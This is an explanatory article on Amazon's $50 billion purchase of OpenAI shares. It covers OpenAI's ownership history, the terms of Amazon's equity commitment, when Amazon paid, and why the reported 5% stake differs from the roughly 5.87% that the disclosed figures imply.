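# Amazon's 5% stake in OpenAI and who owns the company

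## How OpenAI came to have shareholders

In July 2026 Amazon finished paying for $50 billion of shares in OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The *Financial Times* put the resulting stake at about 5%, according to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, each own several times as much.

Amazon disclosed the payment amounts in a securities filing on 31 July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. The 5% figure comes from a press report, and Amazon declined to comment on it. OpenAI is a private company and has not published a full list of its shareholders, so anyone working out who owns it has to rely on company statements and news reports, and calculate the rest. OpenAI had no shareholders in its first years because it began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shares or owners.

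### Capped profits, 2019 to 2025

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that they would need billions of dollars to buy it. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a new business, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. It was a limited partnership. The original nonprofit ran it as the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners with a claim on its proceeds.

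Investors' returns were capped, hence the name "capped-profit". OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance. For first-round investors it was 100 times the money they put in, and anything above the caps went to the nonprofit. TechCrunch noted at the time that a $10 million investment would have to generate $1 billion before the cap applied. OpenAI expected later investors to get lower multiples, and they apparently did. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, quotes chief executive Sam Altman describing the cap in 2021 as "single digits now".

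A claim like that can't be expressed as a fixed percentage of the company. An investor who put in $10 million under a tenfold cap could never receive more than $100 million, which would be 10% of the total if OpenAI LP paid out $1 billion but only 0.1% if it paid out $100 billion. The investor's share of the company therefore shrank as the company did better, whereas a 1% stake in an ordinary corporation stays 1% at any size. Shareholders in an ordinary corporation also keep whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, but in OpenAI LP that remainder belonged to the nonprofit.

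Investors weren't guaranteed returns below the cap either. They signed agreements that OpenAI's charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the partnership, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the partners' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts.

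The arrangement still drew a great deal of money, including $13.8 billion from Microsoft by October 2025, according to GeekWire. But it became an obstacle to raising more. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, had made a $30 billion investment conditional on OpenAI's conversion to a new structure and could otherwise have cut it to $20 billion, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. That investment is separate from the $30 billion SoftBank promised in 2026. The 2019 partnership with Microsoft, which gave Microsoft extensive rights over OpenAI's work in return for cloud computing, was a second obstacle. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, traced a restriction on OpenAI's fundraising to that deal.

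### The recapitalization of October 2025

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalization, which swaps one set of claims on a company for another. It removed the caps and gave investors, employees and the nonprofit ordinary equity, whose value rises and falls in proportion with the company's. The for-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC (OpenAI Group). A PBC, or public benefit corporation, may earn unlimited profits for its shareholders but must also advance a stated mission and consider the interests of other people. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The board's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that it "remains in control of the for-profit". It keeps that control through special voting rights, whatever the size of its stake.

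The attorneys general of Delaware and California examined the plan. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection. After winning concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division of the equity at closing:

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Value in October 2025 |
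|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | roughly 27% (disclosed) | about $135 billion (disclosed) |
| The Foundation | 26% (disclosed) | about $130 billion (disclosed) |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% (disclosed) | about $235 billion (calculated) |

Both disclosed stakes imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion, since $135 billion is 27% of that and $130 billion is 26%. OpenAI did not disclose how much of the remaining 47% belonged to staff and how much to investors. The table leaves out Amazon's $50 billion because Amazon did not commit it until the following February.

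The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that threshold then, the more shares the Foundation gets.

People dispute whether this exchange was fair. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and came away with 26%. Much depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose the old caps add up to C, and that investors and employees would have received everything up to C and the nonprofit everything beyond it. If OpenAI produces a total of V, and V is larger than C, the nonprofit's old claim would be worth V − C. Its new one is worth 0.26 × V, leaving aside the warrant and later share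 sales. The two are equal when V is about 1.35 times C. The nonprofit is better off with stock if V is below that level, but if V is above it, the nonprofit loses by the exchange, and the loss grows as V rises.

In 2019 OpenAI expected success to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff, which supports the critic's argument. The warrant makes up part of the difference because it pays out in those very successful outcomes. OpenAI also says the nonprofit's directors took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. That is some evidence of care, though the directors were hardly impartial about their own plan.

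### What the percentages count

Microsoft (2025) described its holding as "roughly 27 percent on an as-converted diluted basis". An example of an imaginary company with 100 shares shows what that phrase means and why it matters.

Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which the founder holds 60 and an early backer 40. A new investor offers $250, and the three agree that the company is worth $1,000 before the investment. This is the pre-money valuation. It makes each share worth $10, so the company issues 25 new shares in return for the $250. The company is now worth $1,250, its post-money valuation, because it has $250 more in cash. The new investor holds 25 of 125 shares, or 20%, which is also $250 divided by $1,250. Dividing by the pre-money valuation instead is an easy mistake that always overstates the stake, in this case as 25%.

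The founder still has 60 shares, but they now make up 48% of the company, down from 60%. A fall in a holder's percentage because the company has issued shares to someone else is called dilution. The founder hasn't lost any money, since 60 shares at $10 each were worth $600 before the deal and still are. Existing holders lose money through dilution only if the company sells the new shares for less than they are worth.

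Investors in private companies usually ask for preferred shares, which carry rights that common shares lack, typically including the right to get their original money back first if someone buys the company. If the new investor has this right and the company later sells for only $500, the investor takes the first $250, and the other 100 shares divide the remaining $250, at $2.50 each. Had all 125 shares been common, each would have received $4, and the investor would have received just $100. In a sale at $2,500, the investor does better to convert the preferred shares into common ones and take 20% of the price, or $500. An "as-converted" percentage treats all preferred shares as already converted, so that one count covers every class of share.

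Finally, suppose the company gives its employees options to buy 25 more shares. The company still has 125 issued shares, but its fully diluted share count is 150, which includes every share that options, warrants and convertible securities could create. The new investor has 20% of the issued shares and 16.7% of the fully diluted count. Both figures are correct, so percentages for two stakes in the same company can be compared only if they are calculated from the same share count.

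The October 2025 figures pass that test, though the basis for two of them has to be inferred. Microsoft wrote that its 27% was "inclusive of all owners – employees, investors, and the OpenAI Foundation", and OpenAI published the same joint statement on its own site. The total behind that 27% also counts convertible interests as shares. *Our structure* does not use the word "diluted" for the 26% or the 47%, but those two figures and Microsoft's 27% add up to 100%, so all three almost certainly use the same total.

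The percentages are diluted, but their total leaves out at least one instrument that could create shares later, the Foundation's warrant. OpenAI lists the warrant "in addition to" the Foundation's 26% and notes that it dilutes nobody today. Neither company has published the number of shares behind it. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held rights to OpenAI shares worth $26.8 billion, on top of about $140.2 billion in equity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*.

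Microsoft's announcement also contains a real case of dilution. The company put its stake at about 27%, or 32.5% without the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds. Its share had shrunk by roughly a sixth as OpenAI brought in other investors. The fraction is approximate because Microsoft described the 32.5% as "as-converted" and the 27% as "as-converted diluted", so some of the gap may come from a different way of counting. Microsoft's $13.8 billion investment had still become a holding worth almost ten times as much.

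### The March 2026 round

Once it had ordinary equity to sell, OpenAI went back to investors within months. On 27 February 2026 it announced $110 billion in new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) lists $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finalizes $110 Billion Funding at $730 Billion Value* put the post-money valuation at that stage at $840 billion. When the round closed on 31 March, OpenAI (2026) reported $122 billion in committed capital, which raised the post-money valuation to $852 billion. The extra $12 billion (calculated) came from many other investors, including Microsoft, the investment firms a16z, MGX and TPG, and individuals who put in more than $3 billion through their banks.

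The new price raised the value of the Foundation's stake from about $130 billion to over $180 billion, according to OpenAI, even though the sale of new shares reduced its percentage. In October 2025 OpenAI had described all its equity holders as owning "the same type of traditional stock", but this round added another class. Amazon bought Series C preferred shares, which convert into common shares if OpenAI lists on a stock exchange or has another liquidity event (a transaction that lets holders cash out). Those terms come from Amazon's quarterly filing, as summarised in 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*.

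The $122 billion "committed" includes both money that investors had paid and money they had only promised. Most of Amazon's part was still a promise in March. Amazon had announced an initial $15 billion and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met".

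## What Amazon bought, at what price and when it paid

The contract for the later $35 billion is public, except for some passages that Amazon removed. Amazon and OpenAI Group signed it on 27 February 2026, the day they announced the investment, and Amazon filed it the same day with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), is a letter agreement in which an Amazon subsidiary, Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings LLC, agrees to buy shares from OpenAI Group. Amazon guarantees the payments, so OpenAI Group could collect from Amazon if the subsidiary could not pay. Either side could also ask a Delaware court to order the other to complete the sale.

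The letter covers only the $35 billion. Amazon agreed separately to buy the first $15 billion of shares, and its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice that US companies file after a major event, gives 31 March as the date for that purchase.

### The shares and the price

Amazon's first purchase was of 21,812,252 Series C preferred shares. The commitment shares, which it agreed to buy later, came to another 50,895,254, for a total of 72,707,506 (calculated). Amazon disclosed both share numbers in the letter but no price in dollars. The letter uses the term "Per-Share Purchase Price", which a different contract defines, and Amazon did not file that contract with the letter. But the letter does give the total for the commitment shares to the cent, and the price follows by division:

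$34,999,999,447.98 ÷ 50,895,254 shares = $687.6869 a share

The total is slightly under $35 billion because the companies agreed to exclude fractional shares. At that price, $35 billion buys 50,895,254 whole shares, with $552.02 left over.

Amazon almost certainly paid the same price for its first shares as for the later ones, although the letter includes a dollar total only for the later ones. At $687.6869 each, the first 21,812,252 shares cost $14,999,999,959.90, about $40 short of $15 billion, and one more share would again have taken the total over. At that price, the whole holding cost $49,999,999,407.88 (calculated).

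The contract fixed the price per share, with adjustments for a stock split or a similar change in the share count but not for changes in OpenAI's value. Amazon therefore bought shares at $687.69 each in July 2026, the same price as in March.

### Three ways to buy the commitment shares

Journalists usually described the $35 billion as conditional, as Amazon had in February. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) called it contingent on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Under the letter, either event would have obliged Amazon to buy, but Amazon could also choose to buy before either happened.

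Until OpenAI listed its shares, Amazon could buy some or all of the commitment shares at any time. It had to give written notice, which could be an email, and the sale would take place on the sixth business day after that. If Amazon had met its obligations under the contracts, OpenAI Group could not refuse the sale. It could postpone it only for regulatory reasons, and by no more than 20 additional business days. If another company had agreed to buy OpenAI, Amazon could still have bought the commitment shares up to two business days before the takeover was completed.

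Amazon had to buy all the remaining commitment shares if OpenAI reached what the letter calls a "Mandatory Funding Event". OpenAI Group had two business days to notify Amazon of the event, and Amazon had to buy the shares five business days after the notice arrived. In its 8-K, Amazon described the event as OpenAI "meeting specified milestones" but did not name them. According to PYMNTS, the technology news site The Information reported in February that the conditions could include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that functions at a human level.

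A US stock market listing would also have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares. Amazon's 8-K tied this obligation to OpenAI completing a listing, but the timetable in the letter made the money due earlier. After confidentially filing a Form S-1, the registration document for a public sale of shares, OpenAI Group had to notify Amazon at least six weeks before it expected to list. Amazon then had to pay within four weeks of the notice or five business days of the public S-1 filing, whichever was later, as GeekWire also reported. OpenAI would normally have received the cash before its first day of trading. If an obstacle had delayed the purchase until after the listing, Amazon would have received common stock at the same effective price.

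Even a compulsory purchase had to meet closing conditions. Regulators had to have approved the sale where the law required it, OpenAI Group could not be bankrupt or have agreed to sell itself, and its chief executive or finance chief had to certify that the company had met its obligations. These conditions protected Amazon, which could waive them. If the law allowed only part of a purchase, Amazon had to buy that part and could delay the rest until the legal obstacle was gone.

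Amazon removed some of the most informative passages before filing the letter, saying they were immaterial and confidential. It blacked out the definition of the mandatory funding event and some words at the end of the clause that obliged it to buy after one. It also blacked out the definition of the regulatory approvals, two conditions under the heading "Commercial Agreements", and the meaning of a "Specified Event" that could hold up a purchase. Other clauses show that OpenAI Group had to tell Amazon promptly once its senior managers became aware of a specified event, and that such an event could later end. A lawsuit would fit that description, as would many other things.

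The commitment was due to expire on 31 December 2028 if Amazon had not bought all the shares by then. It would end earlier if either company validly ended the joint collaboration agreement that the two had signed alongside the letter. Amazon would then lose both the duty and the right to buy the remaining shares. Under the collaboration agreement, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would offer services that use OpenAI's models.

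### When Amazon paid

Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing with the SEC, records a $15.0 billion investment in Series C preferred shares for the first quarter. Its second-quarter accounts, which 钛媒体 summarised, report another $13.7 billion for April to June and a final $21.3 billion after 30 June. Dividing each of the two later payments by $687.69 per share gives the approximate number of shares it bought.

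| Period in 2026 | Payment | Shares bought | Total held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $15.0 billion (disclosed) | 21,812,252 (disclosed) | 21,812,252 |
| April to June | $13.7 billion (disclosed) | about 19.9 million (calculated) | about 41.7 million (calculated) |
| July | $21.3 billion (disclosed) | about 31.0 million (calculated) | 72,707,506 (calculated) |

By the end of June, Amazon had paid $28.7 billion, or 57% of the total. It acquired more than two-fifths of its stake in July, so any estimate of its stake based on the June balance would be far too low.

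Amazon most likely made the first payment, of $15 billion, on 31 March, when OpenAI announced that the whole round had closed. In February Amazon had described the payment as an obligation for that date, subject to closing conditions, and its first-quarter accounts confirm that it had paid by the end of that day. They also show that it spent a net $15.4 billion in the quarter on acquisitions, stakes in private companies and similar items, which leaves little room for anything besides OpenAI. However, 张 put the payment in February, and Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, wrote that the money "went in at signing".

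The last payment is often misdated too. Many reports of the completed investment appeared on Saturday 1 August, but Amazon had already disclosed the payment in its filing of Friday 31 July. According to 张, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had received the final instalment "this week". 张 dates that report to 1 August, while Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* dates it to 31 July. Either way, Amazon completed the purchase between Monday 27 July and Friday 31 July 2026.

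Amazon reported a single total for the period after 30 June, so it may have paid the $21.3 billion in more than one instalment. If the last instalment was a voluntary purchase on the letter's standard timetable, Amazon gave notice of it between 17 and 23 July (calculated).

### Whether a milestone released the money

Reports also disagree about why Amazon paid when it did. According to 张, citing the *Financial Times*, OpenAI had neither gone public nor made the AI breakthrough that would have triggered the payment, and Amazon paid early. Drecksler wrote that Amazon's filing "doesn't say which milestones released the money", which assumes that some milestone did. According to PYMNTS, The Information noted that OpenAI had not gone public and that Amazon had not explained the payment.

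Amazon very probably made the second-quarter payment by choice, and the best evidence is the payment's size. Under Amazon's letter, a milestone or a listing would have required it to buy all the remaining commitment shares, but between April and June it bought about 39% of them (calculated). The clause that let Amazon buy at will is the one that expressly allowed it to take "any portion".

This is not conclusive. If the law had allowed only part of a compulsory purchase, Amazon could have bought some shares in the second quarter and the rest once regulators approved. The milestone clause also has blacked-out words directly after the requirement to buy all the remaining shares, and they may have qualified it. None of the press accounts mentions a legal limit or a staged milestone, but the published text does not rule out either.

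The July payment is harder to classify because it bought all the remaining shares. A milestone would have required Amazon to buy them, but Amazon could also have chosen to. A listing is an unlikely explanation, since that clause required payment only after OpenAI had publicly filed an S-1, and OpenAI was still raising money as a private company in November. The main evidence against the milestone is the *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had not reached it. If the test was something close to AGI, it would also be odd for OpenAI to meet it and not announce it.

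Amazon's quarterly reports are consistent with a voluntary payment. In its first-quarter report, Amazon wrote that it could buy the shares "in our sole discretion" and would be obliged to buy only those it had not already bought. The contract allowed Amazon to pay before a milestone without OpenAI relaxing any condition. According to 钛媒体's summary, the second-quarter report gives the amounts and periods but does not attribute either payment to a milestone. This omission is only weak evidence of a voluntary payment, because Amazon had kept the definition of the milestone confidential from the start.

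Amazon paid the $35 billion before it had to, although the price was fixed and it could have waited. Waiting would have let Amazon avoid the purchase altogether if OpenAI had run into serious trouble before reaching a milestone or a listing. But a listing would have made the payment compulsory anyway, and Sam Altman had told CNBC in February that OpenAI was "open to going public at the right time", according to GeekWire. Amazon's right to buy also depended on its collaboration agreement with OpenAI, and Microsoft had raised doubts about whether that partnership was allowed.

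### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when it first invested in 2019, but its rights then narrowed in stages. Under the October 2025 terms, it gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's cloud business before a rival could, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*. AWS already had a $38 billion contract with OpenAI by the time of the February 2026 deal.

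Verdict reported that Microsoft remained the only cloud provider for OpenAI's APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. AWS was to become the exclusive third-party cloud provider for OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage AI agents. Under the collaboration agreement, it would also offer services that use OpenAI's models. Those services need some way to call the models, so Amazon's plans could conflict with Microsoft's exclusive rights.

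Before Amazon completed the investment, the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft had discussed taking legal action over a possible breach of its contract. OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. According to 张, people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the new terms ended Microsoft's near-exclusive control of OpenAI's cloud services and allowed AWS to supply OpenAI with computing power. That description is too broad, because AWS was already selling OpenAI computing power under the earlier contract. Amazon more likely gained the freedom to sell its own customers services that run on OpenAI's models, although the press accounts do not state this explicitly.

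Amazon agreed to put in the full amount only after that renegotiation, according to the same unnamed people. But it had been bound since February to buy the commitment shares if OpenAI reached a milestone or listed, so any new decision after April would have been to pay without waiting for either.

The dates support the newspaper's account. Amazon's first $15 billion was due before the renegotiation, and it paid the other $35 billion from April onwards. The terms of the letter also support it. A successful challenge by Microsoft might have ended the collaboration agreement, which would have ended the share commitment too. Settling the dispute removed that risk and made OpenAI a more useful partner for AWS. It may also have removed a formal obstacle to the purchase, if the undisclosed "Specified Event" covered a claim by Microsoft. But the link between the renegotiation and the payments rests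 on anonymous sources and the order of events, and Amazon has not confirmed it.

### Conversion and lock-up

Amazon expects to be under a customary lock-up if an initial public offering converts its preferred shares into common ones, according to 钛媒体. A lock-up agreement bars existing shareholders from selling for a set period, often 180 days, so that heavy selling does not push down the price just after a listing. Securities law will still restrict how Amazon can sell once the lock-up expires.

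The number of common shares Amazon will receive depends on a conversion ratio. The letter does not state the ratio, and it can change in certain circumstances, including some later share sales. At one for one, Amazon would receive 72,707,506 common shares. Companies also often split their shares before listing to lower the price per share. After a ten-for-one split, Amazon would have 727,075,060 shares, with an original cost of $68.77 each, and would own the same fraction of OpenAI.

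The lock-up also doesn't change how much of OpenAI Amazon owns, but it delays any sale. If it lasts the usual 180 days, Amazon's stake will have a market price for about six months before Amazon can sell any of it on the stock market.

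## What valuation a 5% stake implies

Amazon's contract gives the number of shares it bought, but turning 72.7 million shares into a percentage requires the total number of OpenAI shares, which OpenAI has not published. It has published a valuation, though, and together with the price in Amazon's contract that is enough to work out the total. When a company sells shares, its value at the sale price is:

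company value = price per share × total number of shares

An investor's percentage stake is its shares divided by the company's total shares, or its payment divided by the post-money valuation. Any two of the payment, the percentage and the valuation determine the third. Amazon's $50 billion payment and reported 5% stake imply a valuation of $1 trillion, which is higher than OpenAI's $852 billion valuation.

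### Three calculations

Suppose first that the reported stake is exactly right. If 5% of OpenAI cost $50 billion, the whole company would cost 20 times as much:

$50 billion ÷ 0.05 = $1 trillion

The implied $1 trillion is $148 billion more than the $852 billion post-money valuation that OpenAI announced on 31 March. Amazon made its later payments at the same price per share, so they are not evidence that OpenAI's valuation had risen by July. The $1 trillion comes entirely from treating a rounded press figure as exact.

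The second calculation keeps the 5% but applies it to OpenAI's own valuation:

5% × $852 billion = $42.6 billion

Five percent of $852 billion is $42.6 billion, which is $7.4 billion less than Amazon paid. Taken literally, that figure would mean Amazon received about 61.9 million shares for its $50 billion, at roughly $807 each. Under the contract, it bought 72.7 million at $687.69. Multiplying the valuation by the percentage is an easy mistake because press reports print the two figures together. 张 puts them in one sentence and calls the stake's value considerable, but doesn't multiply them.

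The third calculation leaves the 5% out and uses only figures from the two companies:

$852 billion ÷ $687.6869 a share = about 1,239 million shares

72.7 million ÷ 1,239 million = 5.87%

Dividing $50 billion by $852 billion also gives 5.87%. This quickly checks the arithmetic, but it doesn't independently confirm the result because the price per share cancels out.

Of the 1,239 million shares (calculated), about 1,062 million correspond to the $730 billion pre-money valuation and about 177 million to the $122 billion of new money. Amazon's shares make up 41% of the new ones. The calculation assumes that OpenAI used Amazon's price to value the whole company. That is what a post-money valuation normally means, and Amazon bought under the same purchase agreement as the round's other investors.

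### What the $852 billion includes

The 5.87% figure is correct only if OpenAI's valuation already includes all $50 billion from Amazon. In its 8-K, Amazon described the later $35 billion as "separate from and in addition to" the $15 billion it was investing in OpenAI's "current funding round", so a reader could conclude that the round, and therefore the valuation, excluded the $35 billion.

But OpenAI counted Amazon's full $50 billion in both the $110 billion it announced in February and the $122 billion at closing, and Bloomberg counted the round the same way. If OpenAI had left out the $35 billion, adding it would have raised the valuation to $887 billion and put Amazon's stake at 5.64%, which is still closer to 6% than to 5%.

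OpenAI's valuation rose during the negotiations because the round grew. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Funding on Track to Top $100 Billion in Latest Round* (2026) reported on 19 February that the valuation including new money could exceed $850 billion, up from an expected $830 billion, while the pre-money valuation stayed at $730 billion. Each additional investor reduced the percentage that Amazon's $50 billion would buy, from 6.02% at $830 billion to 5.95% at the $840 billion implied by the February announcement, and then to 5.87% at $852 billion (all calculated). A reporter using an older valuation would therefore have calculated a larger stake.

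The 5.87% figure has a small margin of error because OpenAI rounds its valuations. If the $852 billion is correct to the nearest billion, Amazon's stake is 5.87% to two decimal places. If the $730 billion is correct only to the nearest $10 billion, the stake could be anywhere from 5.83% to 5.90%.

### Why rounding does not close the gap

A 5.87% stake rounds to 6%, and it would have to be below 5.5% to round to 5%. The table shows what different percentages would require if the number of shares and the price stay as they are in Amazon's contract.

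| Amazon's stake | Total OpenAI shares | Difference from 1,239 million | Company value at $687.69 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1,212 million | 27 million fewer | $833 billion |
| 5.87% | 1,239 million | none | $852 billion |
| 5.5% | 1,322 million | 83 million more | $909 billion |
| 5% | 1,454 million | 215 million more | $1 trillion |
| 4.5% | 1,616 million | 377 million more | $1.11 trillion |

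All the figures in the table are calculated. Even if the stake were 5.5%, OpenAI would be worth $57 billion more than it announced. A stake of exactly 5% would require 215 million additional shares, more than OpenAI sold to all investors in the March 2026 round.

Dropping everything after the decimal point does turn 5.87% into 5%, as it would any stake from 5% up to just under 6%. This is a poor way to report a percentage, but people do it, especially when they want a short headline.

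### Where the 5% came from

The figure comes from the *Financial Times*, and the accounts that cite the newspaper all qualify it. 张 wrote "about 5%" in the article but dropped "about" from the headline, and Insider Monkey wrote "roughly 5%". Lee (2026), in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*, also called it "about a 5% stake", without naming a source. Lee's article appeared on 3 August and Insider Monkey's the next day, both after the *Financial Times* story. Agreement among the three accounts adds little support to the number, because all three probably rely on the same newspaper report.

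张 did not say how the newspaper arrived at the 5%. 张 attributed the account of OpenAI's talks with Microsoft to unnamed people familiar with the matter, but gave no source for the size of the stake. The newspaper may have got the percentage from someone who had seen OpenAI's list of shareholders, or a reporter may have calculated it by dividing $50 billion by a valuation. Amazon declined to comment on the percentage.

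Amazon does not appear to have disclosed the 5% figure in its filing of 31 July. 钛媒体's summary of the filing lists the payments and the conversion terms but no percentage, and it would be odd for Amazon to decline to comment on a number it had just filed with the SEC. 张's article could give the opposite impression, because one passage begins with the filing, describes the payments and ends with the stake rising to about 5%.

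Amazon's first-quarter report has no percentage either. It includes the amount Amazon had invested, the class of shares and an explanation of how Amazon accounts for them. Some accounting methods allow outsiders to calculate an investor's stake. Under the equity method, which companies generally use when they have significant influence over a business, an investor records its share of that business's profit or loss every quarter. Microsoft uses this method for OpenAI. The technology writer M.G. Siegler described how Matt Rosoff of *The Register* used Microsoft's accounts and its percentage to estimate OpenAI's quarterly loss. Anyone who knew the loss could reverse the calculation to find the percentage.

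Amazon records its OpenAI shares as an investment in a private company and changes the recorded value when it can observe a new price or when the investment has lost value. It does not use the equity method, so its accounts have no line for its share of OpenAI's losses, and readers cannot infer anything about Amazon's stake from OpenAI's total loss.

### Whether OpenAI issued more shares after March

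Amazon's percentage would have fallen if OpenAI had issued new shares to other investors between the end of March and the end of July. To reduce the stake to 5.5%, OpenAI would have had to issue 83 million shares, or 6.7% of the March total. At the March price, investors would have paid $57 billion for them, nearly half the size of the March 2026 round. To reduce the stake to exactly 5%, OpenAI would have had to increase the total by 17%, and investors would have paid $148 billion at the same price. A higher share price would have raised both amounts.

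None of the reports of Amazon's final payment mentions a share sale on that scale, and 张 still put OpenAI's valuation at about $852 billion on 1 August. The November 2026 round came too late to affect a percentage published in the summer.

OpenAI can also issue shares without raising money, such as by granting them to employees or using them to buy another company. Smaller issues attract less attention than a funding round. But much of what looks like new stock would not have changed the total. Exercising an employee's option doesn't change the total if it already includes options, and an employee who sells shares to an investor is selling existing ones.

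OpenAI's figures for the Foundation give a rough idea of how fast the total number of shares can grow. The Foundation held 26% in October 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI valued the Foundation's holding at over $180 billion, which is at least 24.7% of the $730 billion pre-money valuation. If the Foundation's number of shares had not changed, the total had grown by about 5% at most in those four months (calculated). Growth of another 5% in the four months from the end of March to the end of July would have left Amazon with about 5.6%.

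This estimate is not precise enough to rule out new shares as the explanation. If the Foundation's 26% was almost 26.5%, the total number of shares could have grown by about 7%, and the same growth after March would have put Amazon just below 5.5%. But that requires every uncertain number to fall at the favourable end of its range. New shares probably reduced Amazon's stake a little by July, but are unlikely to have reduced it to 5%.

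Unpaid commitments, which the $852 billion also counts, would instead have raised Amazon's percentage. If other investors still owed $30 billion at the end of July, and OpenAI had not yet issued the shares for it, Amazon would have held about 6.1% of the stock already issued, on the same basis.

### Options, warrants and conversion

A different share count could also explain the gap. OpenAI's valuation implies 1,239 million shares, but OpenAI has not said what that number includes. Verdict described the February valuation as $730 billion pre-money or "$840bn fully diluted". If that label is accurate, the total already includes employees' options. However, $840 billion is also $730 billion plus the $110 billion of new money, so Verdict may have used "fully diluted" to mean post-money.

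If the total of 1,239 million includes options, counting only issued shares moves Amazon's calculated stake further from 5%. For example, if 10% of that total were unexercised options, Amazon would hold 6.5% of the issued shares.

Different share counts could explain the gap only if OpenAI's valuation used a narrow count and the *Financial Times* used a wider one. The wider count would need at least 83 million more shares, or 215 million more for the stake to be exactly 5%. An option pool could be that large, since 215 million shares would be about 15% of the wider total. But investors in private companies normally insist on including the option pool when they set the price, because otherwise the options would dilute them soon after they paid. OpenAI's earlier practice also suggests a wide count, because the total used to calculate Microsoft's 27% stake in October 2025 included employees'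 interests.

The Foundation's warrant, which the October percentages left out, may better explain the 5% figure. Someone with access to OpenAI's full records could have reached about 5% by counting the warrant and every share reserved for future grants. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that the newspaper's figure came from such a count.

Amazon's preferred shares could also convert into less than one common share each. Amazon would have 5% on an as-converted basis if each share converted into about 0.84 of a common share and nobody else's holding changed (calculated). That would be unusual, because preferred shares normally start at one for one. The letter between OpenAI and Amazon has a clause that protects Amazon if OpenAI issues stock on terms that trigger an adjustment for other Series C holders. Such clauses usually apply when a company sells new shares for less than earlier investors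 paid, and they give those investors more common shares for each preferred one. Amazon gets the same adjustment on the commitment shares, including any it had not yet bought by then. The clause could therefore raise Amazon's percentage, but it gives no reason to expect a lower one.

### Votes and other bases

A share of the votes can differ from a share of the equity, and the letter shows that OpenAI has at least one unusual class of stock. It mentions a "Series C-NV Preferred Stock" alongside the Series C that Amazon bought. The letter doesn't define "NV", but in the name of a share class it usually means nonvoting. (Amazon's purchasing subsidiary also has "NV" in its name, most likely because it is a Nevada company.)

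If some investors hold nonvoting shares, the holders of voting shares have a larger percentage of the votes than of the equity. Amazon's voting percentage would then be above 5.87%, unless other holders had extra votes per share. The Foundation has special voting rights, so a figure below 5.87% is possible. But 张's phrase for the 5% means the proportion of shares held, and none of the accounts connects the number with votes.

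By the end of June Amazon had paid $28.7 billion, which at the March price bought only 3.4% of OpenAI (calculated), so an out-of-date balance doesn't explain the 5% figure either. Mistakenly dividing by the pre-money valuation gives 6.8%, which is too high.

A higher share price raises the value of Amazon's shares along with the value of the company, so dividing Amazon's $50 billion by a newer valuation understates its stake. A reporter could have reached 5% this way, using a valuation of about $1 trillion. The $1.25 trillion valuation of November 2026 would give 4%. There is no sign that the *Financial Times* made this mistake, and the $852 billion in 张's account is evidence against it.

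The reported 5% is 15% below 5.87%, a gap that a difference in method could explain. Microsoft's two figures for its own stake, 32.5% and 27%, differ by a similar proportion, with the lower 17% below the higher. But Microsoft explained why its figures differed, and the 5% came with no comparable explanation.

Loose reporting remains the most likely reason for the gap between 5% and 5.87%. This explanation doesn't require undisclosed shares, and it fits both the "about" that accompanied the number and the $852 billion valuation that 张 printed beside it. The main reason to doubt it is that a careful newspaper would normally call 5.87% "almost 6%". If the *Financial Times* got its figure from someone who knew OpenAI's full share count, 5% may be accurate for a broader count of shares that neither company has described.

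### Which figure to use

The best figure depends on what someone wants to know.

| Purpose | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The share of OpenAI that Amazon's $50 billion bought | 5.87%, or just under 6% | Calculated from disclosed figures |
| The stake that the press reported in August 2026 | About 5% | Reported by the *Financial Times* |
| OpenAI's valuation at the price Amazon paid | $852 billion | Disclosed by OpenAI |
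| The value of Amazon's shares at that price | $50 billion | Calculated from disclosed figures |
| OpenAI's total shares after the March 2026 round | About 1,239 million | Calculated from disclosed figures |
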